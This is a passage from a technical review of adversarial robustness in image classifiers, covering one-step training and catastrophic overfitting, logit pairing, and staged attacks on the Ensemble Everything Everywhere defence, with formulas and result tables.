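$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta, y)$$

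Both solutions give the same low training loss. The second is possible because the weights determine the gradient as well as the prediction, so training can weaken the attack instead of strengthening the network. The transfer results support this explanation. One-step examples made with the undefended network gave Inception v4, which also had no defence, an error of 39.2%. Those made with the trained network gave it an error of only 31.1%, so the trained network was producing weaker attacks.

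In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. In a larger ImageNet network, this raised the loss from a one-step attack from 8% to 14% of the loss from an iterative attack, close to the 17% of an undefended network. The worst error under transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. But iterative attacks that used the network's own gradient still succeeded about as often as before. Ensemble training had made the gradient more useful without removing most of the adversarial examples, so a more regular loss surface does not by itself show that a network is robust.

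Another of their experiments shows why a plot for one picture can mislead. For each of 500 pictures, they searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal changes that were roughly aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. When they attacked the one-step-trained network at the larger budgets, they found none for about 80% of the pictures and at least 90 for most of the rest. A plot along the gradient could therefore suggest that the network has no weaknesses or that it has them in almost every direction, depending on the picture.

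The bump develops during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained one CIFAR-10 network against FGSM and another against PGD, and plotted each network's loss along the signed gradient and a random direction. After 4,000 training iterations, neither surface was sharply curved, and FGSM and PGD raised the FGSM-trained network's loss by similar amounts. After 60,000 iterations, that network's surface was sharply curved, and PGD raised its loss far more than FGSM did. The PGD-trained network's surface stayed smooth. As the FGSM step grew, the PGD-trained network's average loss rose steadily, while the FGSM-trained network's average loss went up and down.

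One-step training does not always fail. Mądry and colleagues note that with a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples. One-step training starts to fail when the budget extends past the region where the loss roughly follows its slope at the original picture.

### Measuring the distance from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turned this idea into a number. The slope at a picture predicts that a change δ will raise the loss by $δ^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$. Their local linearity measure is the largest gap within the budget between the actual loss and this first-order prediction:

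$$\gamma(ε, x) = \max_{\delta \in S} \left| L(x+δ) - L(x) - δ^{\top} \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

If the slope predicts a rise of 0.3 and the loss actually rises by 2.3, the gap for that change is 2. The measure is useful because it limits how much damage an attack can do:

$$L(x+δ) \le L(x) + \left|δ^{\top} \nabla_x L(x)\right| + \gamma(ε, x)$$

Suppose the loss on the picture is 0.1, no change within the budget is predicted to alter the loss by more than 0.2, and γ is 0.1. The loss within the budget then cannot exceed the sum of these numbers, 0.4, so the true label keeps more than half of the probability and the prediction stays correct. If γ is 10, the limit is 10.3, which is too high to be useful.

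In practice this is not a guarantee, because γ must itself be found by maximisation. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 steps of PGD, which can miss the largest gap just as an attack can miss an adversarial example. A low estimate could therefore mean that the search failed, although a high one proves that the surface is far from linear.

While CIFAR-10 networks were being trained against PGD with a budget of 8/255, γ reached values around 10 with one or two steps and was around 0.1 with four or more. Robust accuracy was 0% with one or two steps, 45.91% with four, and 46.14% with sixteen.

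A second experiment compared adversarial training with a method that penalises γ directly. Both methods used only one or two PGD steps during training. The final attack targeted every wrong label in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts.

| Training method | PGD steps in training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Plotted surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | jagged |
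| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | jagged |
| Linearity penalty | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% | smooth |
| Linearity penalty | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% | smooth |

The plots show the loss around one test picture of a deer. For the two-step networks, they agree with the attack results, since the network with 0% accuracy under attack has a jagged surface and the one with 44.50% has a smooth surface. The one-step network with the linearity penalty also has a smooth surface, but it has almost no robustness. A loss can rise evenly and still rise enough to change the prediction well within the attack budget. A smooth surface makes the slope more useful to an attacker, so the network is protected only if the total rise is small.

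The jagged surfaces also gave little protection against an untargeted gradient attack with the same number of steps and restarts, which reduced both adversarially trained networks to 0% accuracy. Whether a surface masks the gradient therefore depends partly on the attack, since a surface that stops an attack with the few steps used in training may not stop one with a few hundred.

Qin and colleagues' method did better than adversarial training when they used its full penalty, which also limits the slope. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it reached 47.0% robust accuracy using two PGD steps in training, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 54.43% to 48.79% as the attack got stronger, while their network's fell only from 53.32% to 51.14%. They suggest that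 even standard PGD training may mask the gradient to some extent.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A useful loss surface can become misleading very quickly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network in one-step training suddenly loses nearly all of its robustness to PGD, often within a single pass through the data. Its accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time and can even exceed its accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a researcher who tracks only FGSM accuracy would mistake the collapse for an improvement. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified the problem in 2020 and found that starting FGSM from a random point near the picture could prevent it. But a random first step does not always help. Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network with one, and it was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD.

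In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, then tested them with FGSM steps longer or shorter than the one used in training.

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
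| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

For the FGSM-trained network, accuracy under FGSM rises from 38.17% to 91.33% as the budget grows from 3/255 to 5/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 5/255 may also change it by 3/255, so the larger step must overshoot adversarial examples that the smaller one finds. Running FGSM at just a few step sizes reveals this without a plot or a stronger attack. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, as it should.

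Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting. FGSM always moves the same distance, so training lowers the loss at that distance and leaves it high at shorter distances. Their loss plots show this for CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). One unit on each axis is one full FGSM step. In ordinary networks, the surface near the picture was uneven but followed no consistent pattern. In the collapsed networks, it had a bump near the picture on all three datasets and flattened out further along the FGSM direction. This shape is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset, especially as the accuracy figures point to the same overshoot.

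### Using curvature to choose the step

A bump means that the gradient changes between the picture and the FGSM example. Teymourian and colleagues measure this change with PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the attack step:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x'),\; \nabla_x L(x' + δ)\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the picture with some random noise added. The value is 1 on a perfectly linear surface. For a short step of size α in direction $v$, the gradient changes from $g$ to about $g + αHv$, where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. Only the part of $Hv$ at right angles to $g$ turns the gradient, so

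$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{α^2}{2} \cdot \frac{\lVert (Hv)_{\perp g} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

PertAlign thus gives information about curvature without requiring $H$, which would have over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. One-step training already computes the first gradient for the attack and nearly all of the second for the weight update, so measuring PertAlign takes almost no extra work. In one FGSM training run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. GradAlign, an older measure, fell at the same time as PertAlign but requires an additional gradient.

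SORA, the training method, uses the same pair of gradients to adjust the length of the attack step. Let $p$ be the sign of the first gradient $g$, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size α along $p$. The slope in this direction is $\lVert g \rVert_1$ at the start (the sum of the absolute gradient entries) and $p^{\top}g'$ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks where it reaches zero:

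$$α^* = \frac{α}{1 - p^{\top}g' / \lVert g \rVert_1}$$

If the slope halves over a step of 8/255, the estimated peak is at 16/255. If the slope reverses completely, the peak is at 4/255, and the full step ends past it, where the loss is no higher than at the start. Training on that point would teach the network nothing about the peak that the step skipped.

In practice, SORA simplifies the formula by replacing the numerator with a constant, capping the step at twice the budget and estimating the slope ratio from earlier batches. It then draws a random step size between zero and $α^*$ for each colour value of each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the estimated step stayed at the cap for almost the whole run, so curvature had little effect there. On PathMNIST, the step changed constantly, and removing the estimate lowered robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

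### Adversarial training in 2026

Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues emphasise the fixed step size. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats both catastrophic overfitting and backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a network to respond to a planted pattern, as overfitting to a trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. These explanations may be compatible, since this drift could produce the bump.

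One-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 often fail on other datasets. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues report a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 35.54% for SORA and 1.90% for N-FGSM, an established method that adds extra noise before the FGSM step. They kept each method's published settings, which fairly tests whether it works without tuning but makes the gap look larger than it has to be. With different settings, N-FGSM's robust accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 18.84% to 37.08% on PathMNIST, though the same change lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. The short PGD attack also greatly overstated N-FGSM's robustness on PathMNIST, where the published settings gave 18.84% under 10-step PGD but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing such methods.

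Many-step training remains the standard that faster methods are meant to match. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for a budget of 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models for 4/255. Even many-step training needs checking for masked gradients. *Auto-ART* cites evidence of masking under some training settings in TRADES, a PGD-based method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered pictures.

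## Logit pairing: what an uneven surface did and did not show

Like TRADES, logit pairing adds to the training loss a penalty on the network's outputs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three versions, two of which need no adversarial examples and so take little more computation than normal training. All three can make the loss surface uneven, but strong attacks broke only some of the resulting networks.

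### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial logit pairing compares each training picture $x_i$ with an adversarial version of it, $\tilde{x}_i$. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits for a picture and $m$ is the number of pictures in a batch, training minimises

$$J + \frac{λ}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \rVert^2$$

$J$ is the usual loss on a mixture of original and adversarial pictures, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label an altered cat picture as a cat, but not that the altered picture is more similar to its original than to other cat pictures.

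Clean logit pairing uses only unaltered pictures and pairs them at random, so most pairs have different labels:

$$J_{\text{clean}} + \frac{2λ}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_{i+m/2}) \rVert^2$$

This looks counterproductive, since a cat and a dog should get different logits. But suppose a network gives the cat logits of 3 and 0 and the dog logits of 0 and 3. The squared distance between them is 18. If the 3s shrink to 1s, the distance falls to 2 and both answers stay the same, so the network can satisfy much of the penalty just by making its logits smaller. Kannan and colleagues had included clean pairing only as a comparison, and its high accuracy under attack surprised them. They suspected that small logits were the reason and tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit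 Squeezing*, write this loss as

$$J_{\text{clean}} + β \lVert f(X) \rVert_F$$

where the last term is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in the batch.

Small logits alone do not make a network robust. Shafahi and colleagues estimate the change per pixel needed to turn the true label $y$ into another label $j$ by assuming that the logits change linearly:

$$ε_L = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

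If the true label leads by 2 and the denominator is 10, a change of 0.2 per pixel closes the gap. Halving every logit halves both numbers, so the change needed is still 0.2. Squeezing therefore helps only if the slopes shrink by more than the lead does. On MNIST, this seemed to require random noise on the training pictures. With a squeezing weight of 2, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0.00% without noise and 79.13% with it. However, like the indicator of Yu and colleagues, $ε_L$ describes the surface only close to the picture, so a masked gradient can inflate it.

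### The original claims

Kannan and colleagues reported these robust accuracies against an attacker with full access to the network. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Adversarial logit pairing | Cheaper penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (clean pairing) |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 27.9% | – |

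The ImageNet result attracted the most attention, because earlier defences had scored 1.5% at best. But it was tested with short attacks, which used at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 within a budget of 16/255. The steps therefore totalled at most 20/255, barely more than the budget. On MNIST, the attack used 40 steps from a single random start. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed.

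### The released ImageNet model

Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of pictures, and the model classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

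Their plots, along the signed gradient and a random direction, showed that the defence sometimes produced a "bumpier" surface with a dip in the loss close around the picture. They also recorded the loss at each step of an attack. Across pictures, the attack generally took more steps to succeed on the defended network than on an undefended one. But at the full budget, both networks were roughly 0% accurate. The dip is a plausible explanation for the delay, because an untargeted attack has to climb out of it first, and a short attack may run out of steps before it does.

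In other networks, a longer attack path can be a sign of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tracked 20-step PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, for one ordinary network and two trained against PGD with different budgets. The two PGD-trained networks had similar average loss curves despite a substantial difference in robust accuracy, and the number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished them better. For the logit-paired ImageNet network, the same measure would have been misleading, because the extra steps only delayed the failure.

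The 0.6% and the 27.9% come from different networks. The 27.9% was measured on an InceptionV3 network, while the attacked model was, according to the code page *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, a ResNet-v2-50 for 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the method does not reliably produce robust networks, but it does not show how robust the original network was.

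Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that logit pairing training differs from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues in two ways. The training includes the loss on unaltered pictures, and on ImageNet it used targeted adversarial examples, which are not necessarily the worst case for the true label.

### Searching over attack settings

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties, mostly on networks they trained themselves. They first tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then ran the best settings from many random starts. Their MNIST results, for 1,000 test pictures and a budget of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, were:

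| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

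The first column uses the standard settings for MNIST. A step of 50 is almost two thirds of the budget, so it can carry the attack over small bumps in the loss surface that would stop an attack with a step of 2.55. For logit squeezing, using more and larger steps lowered accuracy under attack by 31.6 percentage points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34. For adversarial training, the same two changes lowered it by 2.5 and 4.7 points.

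Restarts rarely change reported robustness this much. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes their effect as marginal, so a large drop when restarts are added suggests a problem with the attack.

Adding logit pairing to full adversarial training appeared to help by 1.4 points under the weaker, standard attack settings, but to hurt by 2.3 points under the strongest attack. With 1,000 pictures, neither difference is large enough to show whether logit pairing helps or hurts.

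### Histograms of the final loss

Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD on a network trained with clean logit pairing, from 10,000 random starts around a single MNIST picture, and drew a histogram of the final losses. They repeated this for the first 16 test pictures. A vertical line in each histogram marks a loss of 2.30, above which the network's answer must be wrong.

For some pictures, only a few starts reached a loss beyond the line. The share of runs that do so gives a rough estimate of how likely a single start is to succeed. If that share is $q$, the chance that at least one of $r$ independent starts succeeds is

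$$1 - (1-q)^r$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time with one start, 9.5% with 100 starts and more than 99.9% with 10,000. An evaluation with one start would almost certainly count such a picture as robust. The true chance of success may be somewhat higher than the estimate from the histogram, because the model can also misclassify the picture at a lower loss.

The histogram measures how much the attack's result depends on its starting point, which readers can only guess from the surface plot. In the earlier experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the final losses around each picture were close together, so the result from one start was usually a fair guide to the rest. One start is not a fair guide when the losses are widely spread. Neither a narrow nor a wide spread rules out a higher maximum that PGD never reaches from any start.

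Running 10,000 starts of 200 steps takes up to two million gradient computations per picture. The code page *evaluating logit pairing methods* therefore offered the models to other researchers as a test for attacks that need less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) tested them with a random search that changes square patches of the picture and uses no gradients. A single run of at most 20,000 queries to the network lowered robust accuracy on MNIST to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing. This strongly confirms that the adversarial examples already existed and that the surface had kept gradient attacks from finding them.

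An attack that doesn't use gradients can still have this problem. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates the slope from the network's outputs at random nearby points. An estimated slope can lead to the same local maxima as an exact one. In one SPSA run, accuracy under attack was 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing.

### Similar surfaces, different robustness

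Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random sign vectors. Such plots tend to look flat, so visible bumps are notable. On MNIST, each vector had a size of 38.25, half the attacker's budget, so adding both in full stayed within the budget. The surfaces for clean logit pairing had many local maxima. Those for adversarial logit pairing without adversarial training had a local maximum at the original image.

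A loss peak at the original picture hinders an untargeted attack, because the gradient from a nearby start can lead straight back to that picture, which the network classifies correctly. The plots alone gave as much reason to distrust this network as the one with clean pairing. Yet this network's robust accuracy was still 88.9% after 10,000 starts, compared with 4.1% for clean pairing.

Whether a network with an uneven surface is robust depends on the height of maxima that the plots do not show. If every peak stays below the loss at which the network's answer changes, the network is robust however rough the surface looks. If a few peaks rise above that loss among many lower ones, an attack that stops at the first peak it reaches will overstate the robustness. An uneven surface is therefore a reason to distrust a failed attack and run a stronger one, but it is not evidence that the stronger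 attack will succeed.

The training losses make the MNIST result less surprising. "Without adversarial training" here means that the network learned labels only from unaltered pictures. The pairing term still used PGD examples and pulled their logits towards those of the originals, so the network learned indirectly to give both the same answer. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing keep the logits small at the training pictures and their noisy copies, but they never search for a harmful change within the budget, and their losses don't control the logits in the rest of the box.

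The robustness of adversarial logit pairing did not carry over fully to harder datasets. With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, Mosbach and colleagues found:

| Training | CIFAR-10, short attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack | Tiny ImageNet, short attack | Tiny ImageNet, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
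| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it were targeted. The short attack took 10 steps, and the strongest took 400 steps from each of 100 starts. On CIFAR-10, the surfaces for adversarial logit pairing looked fairly suitable for a gradient attack. As the plot suggested, restarts helped the attack little, and 100 starts lowered accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%. The network was still weak, since it got almost nine pictures in ten wrong under attack.

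Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the short attack to 3.6% under the strongest. Both figures come from the same network, so they are clearer evidence of an inflated result than the comparison between 27.9% and 0.6%.

### What pairing adds to adversarial training

Part of the benefit of adversarial logit pairing comes from smaller logits. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show this by multiplying all the logits by a common factor γ. The penalty for one logit of the original picture, $\ell$, and its adversarial counterpart, $\tilde{\ell}$, becomes

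$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, γ^2 (\ell - \tilde{\ell})^2$$

Shrinking γ, the factor that scales the logits, always lowers the pairing loss unless the two logits are equal. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave.

Summers and Dinneen then checked whether the improvement was real. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, the paired network had a robust accuracy of 48.3% and the ordinary adversarially trained one 45.2%. Under SPSA, the figures were 46.1% and 45.4%. They concluded that pairing masks the gradient in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD cannot reveal, but that some of the gain is real. The SPSA test used only 1,000 images, so the paired network's lead is about seven images, which is weak evidence of a real gain.

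Researchers still use the penalty alongside adversarial training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) found that the penalty raised measured robustness but clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and proposed matching the relative sizes of the logits instead of their absolute values.

### A smooth plot and a falling accuracy

The opposite mistake is to trust an attack because the surface looks smooth. Shafahi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with strong logit squeezing and noise, then plotted its loss along two random directions around each of eight images. They judged that the surface had not become "convoluted" and took this as a sign that the defence did not mask the gradient.

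Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8, the network's robust accuracy was 52.30%, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Nine restarts lowered it only to 49.86%, but 1,000 steps lowered it to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues called this a slight decrease and cited it in support of the plots, though they acknowledged that the network was now less robust than the adversarially trained one. An 11-point drop that reverses the comparison is hard to call slight. The smooth plots were consistent with the small effect of restarts, but they did not show that 20 steps were too few.

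## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: separating randomness from masked gradients

A network trained with logit pairing always gives the same output for the same picture, so any bump in its loss plot is part of the loss surface. Other defences add random noise on every run, so their plots mix the shape of the surface with the noise. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), separated the two for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024. They plotted its loss with and without the randomness and then attacked it in stages.

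### Resolutions, layers and CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built the defence mainly from ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet. The defence makes four versions of each CIFAR picture, one at the original width of 32 pixels and the others at 16, 8 and 4. It scales them all back to full size and stacks them, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour.

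The defence then takes predictions from many layers of the network, using an added linear layer at each one to turn the internal activations into logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack fooled the final layer, most earlier layers still favoured the correct label. Attacks on early or middle layers also had little effect on the layers further away. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder than fooling one.

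Averaging the layers' logits would waste this advantage, because one layer with a very large wrong logit could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a rule called CrossMax instead. If $Z_{n,c}$ is the logit that layer $n$ gives to label $c$, CrossMax computes

$$Z'_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{j} Z_{n,j}, \qquad Z''_{n,c} = Z'_{n,c} - \max_{m} Z'_{m,c}$$

and scores each label by the $k$-th highest of its values $Z''_{n,c}$ across the layers. The first subtraction stops any layer from dominating, and the second does the same for labels.

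Suppose two layers give a cat picture logits of (3, 0) and (2, 0) for "cat" and "dog", and an attack has pushed a third layer to (0, 10). The averages are 1.67 and 3.33, so averaging gives "dog". After the first subtraction, the three pairs are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−10, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing, because the highest value for each label is already 0. The second-highest values are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax gives "cat".

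CrossMax also makes the gradient less informative. The $k$-th highest value comes from a single layer, so apart from the subtracted maxima, the gradient for a label reflects only that layer. As the image changes, a different layer can supply that value. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and consider it a strength of the defence. But it could also mask the gradient, since a gradient that keeps switching between layers is hard for an attack to follow.

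"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The defence used no adversarial training, and the best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench had 73.71% and 42.67%. The defence's results come from an ensemble of three complete copies, and the CIFAR-10 result is based on only 128 pictures. A single copy had 53.12% on CIFAR-10 and 46.29% on CIFAR-100.

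For a random network, the measured accuracy also depends on how successful attacks are counted. AutoAttack's last step left the three-copy ensemble with 37.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100, well below the reported 48.16%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say their reported figure is the accuracy when the attacked pictures are fed back into the network. The gap probably arose because some pictures that fooled the network on one run did not fool it on the next. An attacker who can try the same picture several times would therefore do better than the reported figure suggests.

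### Gradients that people can recognise

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued from the appearance of attacks against the defence. They started from a plain grey image, followed the gradient towards a chosen label for 400 steps, and got pictures that people could recognise as that label. In another example, with changes of up to 128/255, the attack drew an edge through a pear and turned it into two apples. The same procedure on an ordinary network produces patterns that look like noise. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a network whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust.

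Two other papers give some independent support for a link between recognisable gradients and robustness. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that recognisable gradients, already known from adversarially trained networks, also occur with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the other direction by training networks directly to have such gradients, and found that this made them significantly more robust.

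However, a general tendency is weak evidence about any one defence. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its gradients were recognisable too, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had broken it with an attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random sets of dropped pixels.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments suggest another explanation for the recognisable pictures. They also attacked a group of seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using noise and random shifts and building the change to the image from many resolutions. The pictures were again recognisable, although ordinary classifiers are not robust. Noise and multiple resolutions can therefore be enough to produce such pictures, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere has both built in. The changes in the pear example were also up to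 16 times the budget used in the robustness tests, so the example shows little about what smaller changes can do.

### Three plots of the same defence

Zhang and colleagues made three plots. In the first, the full defence ran as normal, and the loss surface had many spikes. In the second, they fixed the randomness so that every point used the same noise and shifts, and the surface was smoother but still had a significant local minimum. The third plot shows the loss averaged over the randomness.

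The difference between the first two plots is good evidence that randomness caused most of the spikes. If repeated runs on one picture have a standard deviation of 0.5, two neighbouring points will typically differ by about 0.7 from noise alone. An attack could not reach these spikes or get stuck in them, because they would be somewhere else on the next run, but they do show that the gradient from a single run is unreliable.

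The local minimum in the second plot must have another cause, because the noise was the same everywhere. An attack that descends the plotted loss could get stuck there even with the randomness removed. The plot does not show which part of the defence produced the minimum. CrossMax is an obvious candidate, and a fourth plot using ordinary averaging instead of CrossMax would have tested this.

The three plots match three attacks on a random defence, all of which appear in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019). The attacker can use the gradient from a single run, fix the randomness, or average over it. Fixing the randomness gives the attacker a stable surface to follow, but the resulting picture may fool the network only for that one set of random choices. Averaging takes more computation and lets the attacker search for a picture that works for most sets of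 choices.

### Averaging over randomness and over nearby inputs

The averaging method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make adversarial examples that still work when the camera angle or viewpoint changes. Athalye and colleagues then used it against random defences. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input and $f$ is the network, the attacker follows the gradient of the expected loss:

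$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

Because of this equality, the attacker does not need a formula for the expected loss. At each attack step, the attacker can instead run the network $n$ times with new random choices and average the gradients.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the average only needs to have the right sign. Suppose the true average for a pixel is 0.2 and single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 16 runs 79%, and the average of 100 runs 98%.

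The number of runs needed depends on the defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* used ten and found no significant gain from more. For *DRIFT*, however, raising the number from 10 to 20 lowered robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 by another 6.34 percentage points. An evaluation should therefore keep raising $n$ until the accuracy stops falling.

EOT does not help with a surface that is rough for other reasons, because it estimates the gradient at only one input. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* deals with this by averaging the loss over nearby inputs, a method based on the Weierstrass transform:

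$$\tilde{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In practice, the attacker makes $m$ copies of the current picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the $m$ gradients. The noise level σ determines which features disappear. If the loss has a regular ripple of wavelength λ, smoothing multiplies the ripple's height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$, which leaves less than 1% of it when σ is half the wavelength and 82% when σ is a tenth of the wavelength. Smoothing can therefore remove a narrow local minimum, but a wide one will survive unless σ is so large that the average also blurs the slope the attacker wants to follow.

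Smoothing does not depend on randomness in the network, so it also works on defences that have none. One example is Anti-Adversaries, which puts a layer in front of the network and makes its loss surface discontinuous. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered its robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 63.2% to 43.9%. For random defences, the attacker can average gradients over both nearby inputs and repeated runs, but with 16 nearby inputs and 16 runs for each, every attack step needs 256 gradients.

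### What each stage of the attack achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on 100 pictures with a budget of 8/255. From the third row of this table on, each attack keeps the changes in the rows above it. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | – |
| Longer PGD | 54.0% | 7.8 |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 21.4 |
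| Averaging over randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 5.1 |
| Further changes | 11.3% | 16.2 |

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 14% over the whole sequence.

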